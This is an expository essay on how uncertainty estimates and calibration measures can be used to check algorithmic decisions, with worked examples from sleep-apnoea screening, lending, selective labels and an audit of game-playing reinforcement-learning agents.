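# Using uncertainty estimates to check algorithmic decisions

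## Checking a decision by its stated uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate is any output of a decision system that indicates how far a prediction may be wrong. It can be a probability, an interval, a set of possible labels or a refusal to answer. Hospitals, lenders and courts use algorithms to estimate risks, and some statisticians and computer scientists have proposed using uncertainty estimates to check the decisions that follow. Three parties might want to do this: the user, who acts on the output; the affected person, whom the output is about; and the auditor, an outsider who tests the system on many cases.

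*Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms* (Gray, 2024) illustrates the proposal with BASH-GN, a six-question online questionnaire that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. Gray entered the details of a 54-year-old woman who weighs 90 kg, is 1.56 m tall, has high blood pressure, snores as loudly as she talks and has a neck circumference of 24 cm. The tool returned "30.9%" and "low risk".

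The percentage has at least three readings. It could mean that 31% of patients with similar symptoms have sleep apnoea, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that she has episodes during 31% of the time she is asleep. If the figure is about similar patients, she may well be healthy, and her doctor has to decide whether to test her. If it is about her nights or her hours of sleep, she already has the disorder, and her doctor has to decide on treatment. Only the developers' paper explains which reading is correct. *BASH-GN* (Huo, Quan and colleagues, 2022) fitted the score to estimate the probability that a person has at least 15 interruptions of breathing per hour of sleep, which clinicians class as moderate or severe apnoea. The figure is therefore about similar patients, and a patient labelled "low risk" may still have mild apnoea.

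BASH-GN prints no interval. Gray imagines two it might have printed, [29%, 33%] and [5%, 95%]. The narrow one would suggest a stable result that a doctor can use. The wide one would give almost no information, and Gray concludes that the doctor should then leave the algorithm out of the decision. Some tools in use do print intervals. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe CRASH, which estimates the risk of death or severe disability six months after a brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates a risk of 0.59, with an interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Every value in that range is a high risk. If the interval had run from 0.081 to 0.891, they write, one might doubt that the model could inform a decision about this patient at all.

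### From a score to an action

Turning the 30.9% score into a decision requires a threshold and an action for each side of it. Huo and colleagues set the threshold at 0.427, which balanced sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags) against specificity (the share of people without it whom the tool clears). People the tool flags would be referred for an overnight sleep study.

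That threshold does not reflect how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a missed case does harm *m* and a needless sleep study does harm *n*. For a patient with probability *p* of having the condition, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*n* with referral and *pm* without it, so referral is better whenever *p* exceeds *n*/(*n* + *m*). A threshold of 0.427 suits a doctor who thinks a missed case is about 1.3 times as bad as a needless study. A doctor who thinks it is four times as bad should refer at 0.2, and would send Gray's patient for the study even though the screen shows "low risk". The interval [29%, 33%] lies between those two thresholds, so neither doctor's decision would change within it, whereas [5%, 95%] contains both thresholds, so either doctor's decision could change.

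Researchers disagree about what to do when an interval straddles the decision threshold. Riley and colleagues use the best single estimate to decide what to do for now, and the spread around it to judge whether to seek more information first. In their example, a man would choose a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk were 0.05 or more. The fitted equation puts his risk at 0.051, which favours the biopsy, but averaging over the plausible versions of that equation gives 0.047, which does not. This approach always produces an average, and therefore an answer. Gray doubts that a single probability can represent missing information, and an interval like [5%, 95%] has no average by itself. The disagreement matters mainly when someone has to decide on what is already known. If a sleep study is available, for example, either view gives the doctor a reason to order one.

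The same interval can also justify different decisions for different people. Riley and colleagues give the example of an estimated cancer risk of 0.005, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.10. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might see no reason for a biopsy at any risk in that range, while a healthy man of 40 might worry about the upper end and ask for more tests.

### What "correct" can mean

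Suppose Gray's patient has the sleep study and it records 20 interruptions an hour. Whether "low risk" was wrong depends on which of three things we are checking.

This decision did not match the outcome. Such mismatches are common. In Huo and colleagues' held-out test data, 23% of the people with moderate or severe apnoea scored below the threshold.

A decision can also be justified by the evidence available when someone made it. Two patients with identical values on every predictor may have different outcomes, even under the best possible model. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that this "does not invalidate the prediction". If 31 in 100 women with the same predictor values have the condition, an estimate of 31% for one of them was sound whether or not she had it.

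In her case, though, there is reason to doubt it, because a neck of 24 cm is more than three standard deviations below the mean of about 38 cm among the people whose data produced the model. For Gray's inputs, the published coefficients give about 31%, the same as the tool. With a neck of 32 cm they give 44%, which is above the threshold, and with 38 cm, 55%. Gray chose the inputs only as an illustration, but in a clinic a neck of 24 cm would look like a measuring or typing error. A "low risk" label based on such an error would be unjustified even if the woman turned out to be healthy.

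Finally, a decision can be the right action given the harm each kind of error would do, even if it doesn't match the label, as with the doctor who refers at 0.2. Gray adds that correctness has a moral sense as well as an empirical one. An algorithm's decisions could balance these harms sensibly overall and still concentrate them on one group.

An uncertainty estimate is most directly relevant to whether a decision is justified, because it describes the state of the evidence. It also helps in choosing an action when combined with a judgement about the consequences of each option. It cannot establish whether this woman has sleep apnoea, because at 31% she may or may not have it.

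### Two sources of uncertainty, and a change of population

Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data of the same kind anyone collects, because similar cases turn out differently. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. Another ten thousand completed questionnaires would help the doctor establish whether the number among 100 similar women is 31 or 45, but not which women they are. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what one measures. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that a different source of data, such as a more reliable clinical test, can reduce uncertainty that more of the old data would not.

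A single number can do harm because it doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome or from a lack of data. Gray discusses a case from Goodman and Flaxman, who called it uncertainty bias. For example, a cautious lender might approve applicants only if the lower end of a 95% interval for their group's repayment rate is above 85%. In one group, 2,700 of 3,000 past borrowers repaid; in a smaller group, 27 of 30 did. The observed rate is 90% in both, but the usual approximation gives a lower end of about 89% for the large group and 79% for the small one, so the lender accepts everyone in the large group and rejects everyone in the small one. Borrowers in both groups appear equally likely to default, but the lender knows less about the small group, and the rejected applicants won't be told this. Gray attributes the bias to the system having no way to return "I don't know".

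Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was fitted or tested on and those it is now used on. BASH-GN was developed mainly on data from a study that recorded people aged 40 and over between 1995 and 1998. Huo and colleagues also tested it on a cohort of Wisconsin state employees, who were younger on average and much more often obese, with 26% having a body mass index above 35, compared with 9% in the training data. At the same threshold, sensitivity fell from 0.77 to 0.69, while specificity rose from 0.68 to 0.72. Both groups came from the general population, and the developers call for further testing on clinical populations, whose patients seek care because something already seems wrong.

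Shift is a problem for anyone who relies on a stated interval. Some methods report more uncertainty for inputs unlike the training data, and Bhatt and colleagues mention detecting shift as one use of epistemic uncertainty. But if the patients resemble those in the training data and the relation between their answers and the disease has changed, the inputs don't show the change. An interval that reflects only the size of the training sample also doesn't account for measurement errors, such as a misread tape measure.

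### The case for uncertainty as a check, and two rivals

Gray argues that understanding uncertainty gives people "interrogatable avenues to check the correctness of outputs". These people include the person affected by the decision, who could appeal on the basis of a reported interval of [5%, 95%] but would have nothing to dispute if told only "low risk".

Bhatt and colleagues reach a similar position from research on transparency, which they think has concentrated too much on explanation. Someone can follow the reasons given for a model's behaviour and still be unable to tell whether the model is wrong or knows too little about the case. They propose uncertainty as a complement to explanation, and give the example of a breast-cancer tool with three audiences: doctors who make diagnoses (the users), patients who want to understand them (the people affected), and review boards that look at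 doctors' decisions across many hospitals (the auditors).

The philosopher Onora O'Neill sets a more demanding standard. She holds that organisations should stop trying to increase trust and instead demonstrate that they deserve it. Disclosure alone does not achieve this, so she asks for information that is accessible, intelligible, useable and assessable. The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), whose working group included O'Neill, defines the four terms for scientific data. People must be able to find the data, those who wish to scrutinise them must be able to understand them, others must be able to use them, and it must be possible to judge how reliable the data are and how competent their makers were.

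The statistician David Spiegelhalter applied these demands to algorithms. *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (Spiegelhalter, 2018) calls for trustworthy claims both by a system and about it, and its questions to ask about any single output include "Is the current situation within its competence?" The announcement of his CCIMI *Turing Lecture* lists the uncertainty around an algorithm's current claim as one of several things people should ideally be able to check, along with the algorithm's basis, its past performance and the reasoning behind the claim, all at different levels of expertise. The "30.9%" on the BASH-GN screen is accessible but meets little else of O'Neill's standard. It can be read in three ways, its threshold ignores the consequences of error, and nothing beside it helps a patient judge how reliable it is.

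A rival view is that a model people can read provides a better check. Gray reports that Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, rather than black-box models, even ones that come with an explanation. Spiegelhalter gives the older example of GLADYS, a system that interviewed patients by computer about stomach pain and added up points for and against a peptic ulcer. One patient's points included 4 for smoking, 4 for a family history, and minus 8 because the trouble began less than a year ago. The total was 8, which meant a 68% probability. A patient who does not smoke can find the mistake and take off the 4 points, lowering the probability to about 60% or less. The suspicious neck measurement came to light in the same way, because BASH-GN consists of two short equations with published coefficients that anyone can work through.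 An uncertainty interval would not have pointed to the tape measure. Rudin also maintains that interpretable models need not perform worse. Spiegelhalter repeats the claim and asks in which contexts it holds.

A user can understand how a model works and still not know whether its answer is right. *How to Manage Output Uncertainty* (Zhang and Hußmann, 2021) describes a program that sorts email by a few explicit rules. The user can reconstruct why each message went where it did, but still has to look through the folders to be sure that none is in the wrong place. The argument also applies to uncertainty estimates. The paper distinguishes the confidence a model reports from the user's own uncertainty about whether a given output is correct. The user can still doubt an output with a very high score, because reported confidence can be high for a false output or low for a true one.

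The other alternative is to verify the answer directly. For sleep apnoea, clinicians treat the overnight study as the standard. Where verification is cheap, it is better than any estimate. But Huo and colleagues built their questionnaire because studying every suspected patient would be expensive and would create long waiting lists, and a ten-year risk of heart disease can't be verified until the years have passed. In such settings, an uncertainty estimate has the more modest use of helping to decide which cases should get the expensive check.

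### Four premises

The case for checking decisions in this way comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. The estimate tracks error, so that the system is wrong more often where it reports more uncertainty.
2. The checker can understand the estimate.
3. The checker can act on it.
4. The provider cannot falsify it.

If all four are true, the estimate gives the checker a reason to rely on some decisions and question others. Any of the four can be false while the other three are true.

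Stated uncertainty fails to track errors if a system is confident when it is wrong, or if its estimate never varies. In the training data for BASH-GN, 47% of people had moderate or severe apnoea. A tool that answered "47%" for everyone would be calibrated, meaning that its stated probability matched the observed frequency in that population, but it wouldn't help anyone tell good decisions from bad ones. Bhatt and colleagues note that calibration and accuracy are separate, but they also hold that without calibration the estimates "provide false information". Distribution shift can also stop the estimates from tracking errors after a system has passed its tests.

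A checker can misunderstand what the number measures, as with the percentage of nights. Gray recommends wording such as "31 out of 100", or a picture of 100 figures with 31 marked, which at least makes clear that the number is a count of patients. Intervals are harder to understand, and although Riley and colleagues want every model to quantify its uncertainty, they advise against showing it to every patient by default. A patient with a risk of 0.3 already doesn't know whether she will be among the 30 in 100 who have the outcome or the 70 who don't, and an interval around the 0.3 gives her a second uncertainty to consider. Some patients may only become more anxious. This objection applies less to auditors, who can learn the statistics.

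A checker who understands an uncertainty estimate may still be unable to act on it, because there is no further test, no time for one, or nobody with the authority to reverse the decision. Riley and colleagues quote a member of a patient group who asks whether confidence in a prediction matters at all when only one treatment is available. Gray describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the airspeed sensors froze, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Gray concludes that the autopilot should have shown the pilots what was uncertain and helped them deal with it. The accident also shows that handing over control achieves little when the people receiving it are unprepared. It takes experiments to establish whether people catch more errors when they see uncertainty, and how useful abstention (a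 system's refusal to decide a case) is.

A company that wants to sell a tool has a reason to falsify its intervals by making them too narrow, and one that wants to avoid blame has a reason to make them too wide. A user could not tell from the screen whether [29%, 33%] was calculated honestly or printed beside every score by a careless or dishonest provider. An outsider could recompute the interval, but only with material from the model's development. Riley and colleagues list three options, any of which would be enough: the full set of models refitted to resampled data, the matrix that records how precisely the data determine each coefficient, or the original data with the code. Users of most models get a single risk figure and none of this material.

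## Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes

An auditor can test directly whether a system's stated probabilities match outcomes by running it on a reference set, which is a set of cases with known answers. For example, the auditor can take the cases where the system gave the outcome a 30% probability and check whether it occurred in about 30% of them.

Let *f*(*X*) be the probability that a system states for a case with features *X*, and let *Y* be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The system is calibrated if E[*Y* | *f*(*X*)] = *f*(*X*). This means that, for every probability *v* the system states, the outcome occurs in a share *v* of the cases given that probability. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a program that looks for disease in retinal scans. Half of the scans given a 50% probability of disease should come from diseased eyes,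 as should eight in ten of those given 80%. Because of distribution shift, good calibration on a reference set holds only for populations like that set.

Suppose a screening tool for sleep apnoea states only three different probabilities, and 1,000 patients then have the overnight study:

| Stated probability | Patients | Had the condition | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 60 | 12% | 2 points |
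| 30% | 200 | 78 | 39% | 9 points |
| 60% | 300 | 165 | 55% | 5 points |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. Points on the diagonal mean that the two agree. Here the points for 10% and 30% lie above the diagonal because the tool understated those patients' risk, and the point for 60% lies below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3 percentage points. If a system gives a label and its confidence in that label, the gap is the difference between the confidence and the share of labels that are right.

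### Calibrated and useless

The Brier score, which comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, measures calibration and usefulness together. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the true chance is 30%, stating *q* gives an expected score of 0.21 + (*q* − 0.3)², which is lowest at *q* = 0.3.

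Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reviews how statisticians split the score:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, about 0.003 for the tool in the table. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the observed frequency at each stated value and the overall rate of 30.3%. It is 0.037 for this tool, and it increases as the tool better separates patients with the condition from those without it. The uncertainty term is the score for stating the overall rate for every patient, 0.303 × 0.697 = 0.211. The tool's score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 0.003 − 0.037 + 0.211 = 0.177.

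Like the tool that gave everyone 47%, a tool that gave all 1,000 patients 30.3% would be calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Its discrimination would also be zero, and its Brier score of 0.211 would be worse than the miscalibrated tool's. A doctor using it would refer every patient for the sleep study with a threshold of 20%, and none with a threshold of 42.7%.

Bhatt and colleagues note that researchers usually measure calibration alongside accuracy for this reason, but some do not. Gupta and Ramdas compared ways of correcting the probabilities of image classifiers, and judged them by calibration error alone. The method with the lowest error sorted each class's probabilities into bins and replaced them with observed frequencies, without making the probabilities for each image add up to one. Resin rescored the same predictions, which came from seven models. On images in 100 classes, this method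 cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score (multiplied by 100) from 0.039 to 0.003, but the score itself worsened from 0.327 to 0.865, and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

### Testing one stated probability

If each of the 200 patients at 30% in the table had a 30% chance of apnoea, independently of the others, we would expect 60 to have it, with a standard error of √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6.5. In fact, 78 had it, which is 18 more than expected, or about 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time, so the auditor has good reason to think that 30% is too low for these patients.

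The comparison shows very little when there are few cases. If 8 of 20 patients had the condition, the observed frequency would be 40%, but that is only about one standard error above the stated 30%. Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it. By the usual 5% standard, the auditor would accept any count from 48 to 72 out of 200, and if the true rate were 35%, the count would fall in that range about two times in three.

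The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Loan defaults are not independent when a recession causes many borrowers to default together, and large gaps are then more likely by chance. An auditor who tests many stated values also has to allow for the number of tests, because about one in 20 calibrated values will fail at the 5% standard. The result is worthless if the provider has altered the probabilities for the audit.

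### Bins and sample size

Most systems produce many different probabilities, with few cases at each, so auditors group neighbouring values into bins. The choice of bins can change the measured error. Suppose a system gives 100 patients a 25% probability of having a condition and another 100 a 35% probability, but 35 patients in the first group and 25 in the second have it. If one bin holds all 200 patients, the average stated probability and the observed frequency are both 30%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is 10 percentage points.

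Narrow bins create the opposite problem, because with few cases in each bin, gaps can arise by chance. For a perfectly calibrated tool whose probabilities are all near 30%, the average gap is about 8 percentage points with 20 cases in each bin and under 1 point with 2,000. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that the uncorrected ECE therefore leads people to reject well-calibrated models too often. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) showed in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that if an auditor subtracts an estimate of the part due to chance, the number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to it.

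*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) derives a limit on the number of bins for systems that predict a quantity, such as a temperature, as a full distribution. If such a system is calibrated, the actual values fall evenly across the predicted distributions, so the auditor can divide each distribution into *N* equally likely slices and count how many values fall in each. Suppose the auditor has *n* cases and wants to detect a total departure from evenness of ε, with the chances of a false alarm and a miss adding up to at most *R*. Then *N* should be at most *n*²ε⁴/(8*z*²), where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *R*/2. With 5,000 cases, ε = 0.127 and *R* = 0.1, the limit is about 300 slices.

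Other methods don't require choosing bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) draws the reliability diagram as a step curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. It uses the curve of this kind that fits the outcomes most closely, so the data determine where the steps lie. Departures from the diagonal show miscalibration, and long flat stretches show weak discrimination.

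*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) proposes a measure called rankECE. The auditor sorts the cases by stated probability and computes each case's error, which is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) minus the stated probability. The auditor then multiplies each error by the next one in the list and averages the products. If the tool is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average zero. If the tool gives a probability of 30% for cases where the event happens 39% of the time, the errors average 0.09 and the products average about 0.0081. The expected value of rankECE is zero only if the tool is calibrated, and it never exceeds the squared version of expected calibration error (ECE) that rankECE approximates.

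It can still fall well short of that figure. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that no method can estimate ECE reliably for every system and population, however many cases there are. The stated probabilities might be too high at one value and too low at the next, in a pattern too fine for the data to reveal. This problem does not arise for a tool that gives only a few distinct values, as in the table.

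### Groups that an average hides

Suppose now that 60 of the 200 patients with an estimated risk of 30% have the condition, so the tool looks perfectly calibrated overall. The patients come from two groups of 100, with 45 cases in the first and 15 in the second. Each count is 15 away from the expected 30, or about 3.3 standard errors. The tool clears everyone in the first group because their estimated risk is below its 42.7% threshold, although their real risk of 45% is above it. A doctor who refers patients at 20% sends everyone in the second group for a study, although their real risk is only 15%.

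A provider could, through neglect, produce probabilities that are calibrated for a group but harm some of its members. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that finds most members of a poor community unlikely to repay, puts its effort into modelling other applicants, and gives everyone in the community the same low probability of repaying. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, it is calibrated for the community, but it harms the members who would have repaid.

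Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires a system to be approximately calibrated within every group in a specified collection. The groups may overlap and need not involve protected attributes such as race or sex. But the collection can't include every possible group, because calibration on all of them would require perfect predictions. An auditor who searches the outcomes for people who did worse than predicted will always find some, since some people are merely unlucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to groups that a simple rule can pick out from the recorded data, such as all combinations of four attributes.

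Within each group, the algorithm compares the average stated probability with the observed frequency for the people at each level of stated probability, provided there are enough of them. When the gap exceeds a tolerance, it shifts all their probabilities by the estimated gap. In the example, one group moves from 30% to 45% and the other from 30% to 15%. Correcting one group can create a gap in another that overlaps with it, so the algorithm keeps checking all the groups until none needs correcting. It must eventually stop, because each correction reduces the squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount. For the same reason, the corrections reduce accuracy little, if at all.

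Earlier corrections affect which people are at a given probability level, so repeated checks against one sample could overfit to it. To limit this, the algorithm submits its current predicted probability for a set of people and receives a slightly noisy estimate only if the prediction is well off. Otherwise, it receives only confirmation that the prediction is close enough.

In the original analysis of multicalibration, the number of cases that suffices grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes the best achievable rate for calibration error measured by ECE. If the number of groups can grow as the tolerance ε shrinks, the number of cases needed grows as 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, compared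 with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Reducing the error from 10 points to 1 point therefore takes about 1,000 times as many cases instead of 100. With a fixed number of groups, the rate stays at 1/ε². An auditor who measures the error without repairing it still needs a number of cases that grows at least as fast as 1/ε², according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026).

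Large companies can have enough data to check many groups. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a multicalibration method that runs in production on web services. In live comparisons, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits one curve for everybody, on 24 of 27 models. A hospital with a few hundred patients can check only a handful of groups. More data doesn't help if the records lack the attribute that distinguishes a group.

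### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender can compare its stated probabilities with repayment only for people who received a loan. If it refused a woman who would have repaid, its records won't show the mistake. Yet refusals are the decisions that affected people most want to contest. This problem is called selective labels, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits to 2017 work on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have returned to court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and policing. A clinic that sends only high scorers for a sleep study would not learn what the study would have found in the others.

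The default rate among funded loans can be very different from the rate among all applicants. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) examined consumer loan applications in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. Of these applications, 44.9% were funded, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The data alone are consistent with any default rate among all applicants from 0.9%, if none of the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, to 56%, if all of them would have. In a simulation based on these applications, testing models only on funded cases made some look better at ranking applicants by risk than they were, and made disparities between groups look smaller.

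Applicants' own choices also affect which outcomes can be observed. The applicant records in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, include people the lender refused and people who turned down its offer, but the repayment data cover only those who took out a loan.

Every remedy for the missing outcomes relies on an assumption. The auditor can give extra weight to funded borrowers who resemble refused applicants, or fit a model to the funded cases and extrapolate it to the rest, as Coston and colleagues do. Both approaches assume that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as funded ones with the same recorded features. That is false if a loan officer refused someone for a reason that wasn't recorded.

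If applications are randomly assigned to strict or lenient officers, the lenient officers' extra approvals show how some of the strict officers' refusals would have turned out. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such assignments to obtain exact estimates under stronger assumptions and ranges under weaker ones. The approach assumes that officers affect the observed outcomes only through their decisions, and it provides no information about how applicants whom every officer would refuse would have turned out.

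For those applicants, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) suggests using agreement among experts as a substitute for the outcome. In simulations where outcomes were missing for every case a person screened out, its method of combining expert agreement with observed outcomes did better than the alternatives, except when the experts shared a bias. An auditor who suspects that the officers share a bias therefore can't use the method.

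The most convincing remedy is to collect the missing outcomes. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) proposes approving some of the applicants whom the system would otherwise refuse. If a lender randomly chose 200 refused applicants with a stated default risk of 30% and lent to them, the test with 60 expected outcomes would apply unchanged. The lender would make some bad loans, and in bail or child protection the same approach could lead to someone being injured. The other remedies are also hard to validate on real refusals, because the outcomes are missing. Coston and colleagues simulated their funding decisions and defaults, and the work on multiple decision-makers hid known outcomes in data on 10,459 approved home-loan applications.

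### From averages to particular decisions

Even when every outcome is known, good calibration limits only some kinds of harm. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, consider someone who acts whenever the stated probability reaches a threshold *t*. A needless action has a loss of *t* and a missed case a loss of 1 − *t*, which makes *t* the right threshold for true probabilities. They show that the average loss is at most the ECE above the lowest loss achievable by relabelling the same scores. In the table, a doctor who refers patients at 35% or above would not refer the 200 whose stated risk is 30%. If their true risk is the observed 39%, not referring them adds 0.2 × (0.39 − 0.35) = 0.008 to her average loss, which is below the ECE of 0.043.

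Some measures of calibration don't give this protection. Suppose 75% of patients have a condition, and a tool states 74.9% for everyone who has it and 75.1% for everyone who does not. A tool that stated 75% for everyone would be calibrated, and this tool is always within 0.1 percentage points of that, so a measure based on that distance is almost zero. Yet a doctor who treats patients with a stated probability of 75% or more would treat everyone without the condition and no one with it.

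Because ECE can't be estimated in general, Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error. For each range of stated probabilities, the auditor adds up *y* − *p* over the cases in the range and divides by the total number of cases. The error is the largest absolute value among these results. In the table it is 0.028, from the range that covers 10% and 30%. Auditors can estimate it for any system, and relabelling the scores without reversing their order can reduce a decision-maker's loss by at most twice this error. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) offers a measure that covers every kind of relabelling, provided the decision-maker follows a prescribed rule for responding to the forecasts.

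These guarantees concern an average over all cases, so a small group can bear most of the loss. They also compare a score only with relabelled versions of itself, so a tool that always states the base rate satisfies them perfectly. To find out whether the estimates are right for the decisions they would change, an auditor has to test those decisions separately.

### An audit of game-playing agents

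Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, ran such a test on programs that learn to play video games by trial and error. For each possible move, these programs predict a distribution of future points, and developers use its spread to make the programs choose safer moves. Across 33 training runs, Prasad used three standard methods (QR-DQN, C51 and IQN) on simplified versions of Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix.

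The audit is meant to find moments when the predicted distributions imply a trade-off between risk and reward. Its measure compares the two moves with the highest predicted averages. It is the average distance between their distributions, matched from the worst outcome to the best, minus the difference between their averages. The result is zero if one move is at least as good as the other at every point. If one move always earns 5 points and the other earns 6 or 10 with equal probability, the result is 3 − 3 = 0, and everybody should prefer the second. If the second earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, the result is 5 − 0 = 5, and a cautious player might choose differently from one who cares only about the average.

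A game can restart from a saved position, so Prasad could find the real distributions. In each run he picked 49 positions, ranging from the largest predicted trade-offs to the smallest. For both moves in each position, he restarted the game 2,000 times, forced the move, and let the program play on. He counted a predicted trade-off as refuted if it was larger than the simulated outcomes could support at 95% confidence.

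The audit refuted between 40% and 95% of the top 2% of predicted trade-offs, depending on the game and the method. After correction for the number of tests, it confirmed none in any of the three games. It refuted 79% of the real QR-DQN predictions and 81% when those predictions were shuffled at random among the audited positions, so the programs' strongest predictions were matched to positions no better than chance. In some Breakout positions, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 continuations gave the same score, yet the program predicted a substantial difference in risk.

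An audit that confirms nothing may be unable to detect anything. Prasad tested for this with a game with known risks, in which each step offers a choice between a guaranteed half point and a fair gamble with the same average. The same audit confirmed 96% to 100% of the real trade-offs in this game, including faint ones.

Two earlier versions of the audit were wrong in opposite directions. In the first, copying the saved game also copied its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future. The real outcomes therefore appeared to have no spread, which made all predicted risk look false. The second version used 200 restarts and a fixed threshold of 0.05. Two samples of that size from one distribution differ by about 0.07 on average, and in one position where Prasad measured this, the difference exceeded 0.22 in 5% of trials. The second version "confirmed" two-thirds of the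 predictions, all of which were noise. The final version compares the difference in each position with the difference that chance alone produces there.

The effect on play varied by game. Prasad looked at strongly flagged positions where one move was demonstrably safer, judged by the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. In Breakout, QR-DQN's risk estimates picked the safer move 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing the move with the higher average. In Seaquest, the figures were 34% and 63%. He found no way for a user to tell which situation applied. Recalibration did not help either, because it lowered the refutation rate only by shrinking the largest predictions until they no longer indicated any real trade-off. This leaves a program in much the same position as a forecaster who always states the base rate.

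The refutation rates should not be applied to medical or credit scores. Prasad attributes the false risks to the way these programs learn, using targets they compute from their own changing predictions. Developers usually fit a risk score to outcomes that occurred instead. He also makes no claim about robots or about models that predict future states of the world. His check on a full-size Atari program is weak evidence that his results generalize, because its developers had trained it without the randomness he added for the test.

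If an auditor or user ranks cases by how extreme their estimates are, the top of the list will probably contain a disproportionate share of the largest errors, whatever caused them. The estimates at the top therefore deserve the most testing.

A hospital sees one outcome per patient and cannot repeat the case 2,000 times, so it has to pool patients with similar scores and cannot tell whether any one patient's probability was right. It can concentrate the test on scores near the referral threshold, where an error would change the decision. It can also copy Prasad's control with very little extra work. The auditor first simulates outcomes from the stated probabilities, so that the probabilities are calibrated by construction, and checks that the test accepts them about as often as it should. The auditor then simulates outcomes at a rate 10 points higher than stated and checks that the test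 rejects the probabilities.

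## Whether one person's probability can be tested

Pooling cases tests a method, but a patient or defendant usually wants to know about one probability, her own. A sceptic can argue that nobody could ever show it to be wrong:

1. She has only one outcome, because she either has the condition or doesn't.
2. One outcome is compatible with every probability strictly between 0 and 1.
3. So no observation of her can show that her 30% was wrong.

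The argument is valid and its second premise is hard to dispute, but its first premise is false for events that recur. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, give the example of a doctor who records a patient's migraines over many weeks. The doctor can estimate that patient's own risk if the patient's condition is stable. A parole board can't estimate a prisoner's risk this way because it can't release the same prisoner repeatedly.

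Outcomes from other people don't let us test one person's probability. Imrey and Dawid compare two populations of offenders. In one, everybody has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% are certain to reoffend and 40% never will, so a prediction of 60% is right for everyone in the first population but for no one in the second. If we draw two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.36, that only one does is 0.48, and that neither does is 0.16. Larger samples match in the same way, so we can't tell the populations apart by observing one outcome per person.

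### What the number could mean

Whether an individual probability can be wrong depends on what it means, and *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes several possible meanings. Some apply to groups, such as enumerative probability, which is the share of a finite set of people who have some attribute, and frequency probability, which is the limit that share approaches over endless similar trials. Others apply to a single case. A classical probability is found by counting equally likely outcomes, as in a card game. A propensity, or objective chance, is a tendency in the case itself, much as arsenic tends to kill. A logical probability measures how strongly the evidence supports an outcome, and a personal probability reflects the odds at which someone would bet, given the information they have.

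People switch between these meanings without noticing. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the figure to the website of a testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. That figure is a rate for a group, and Dawid asks whether she was right to take it as her own risk.

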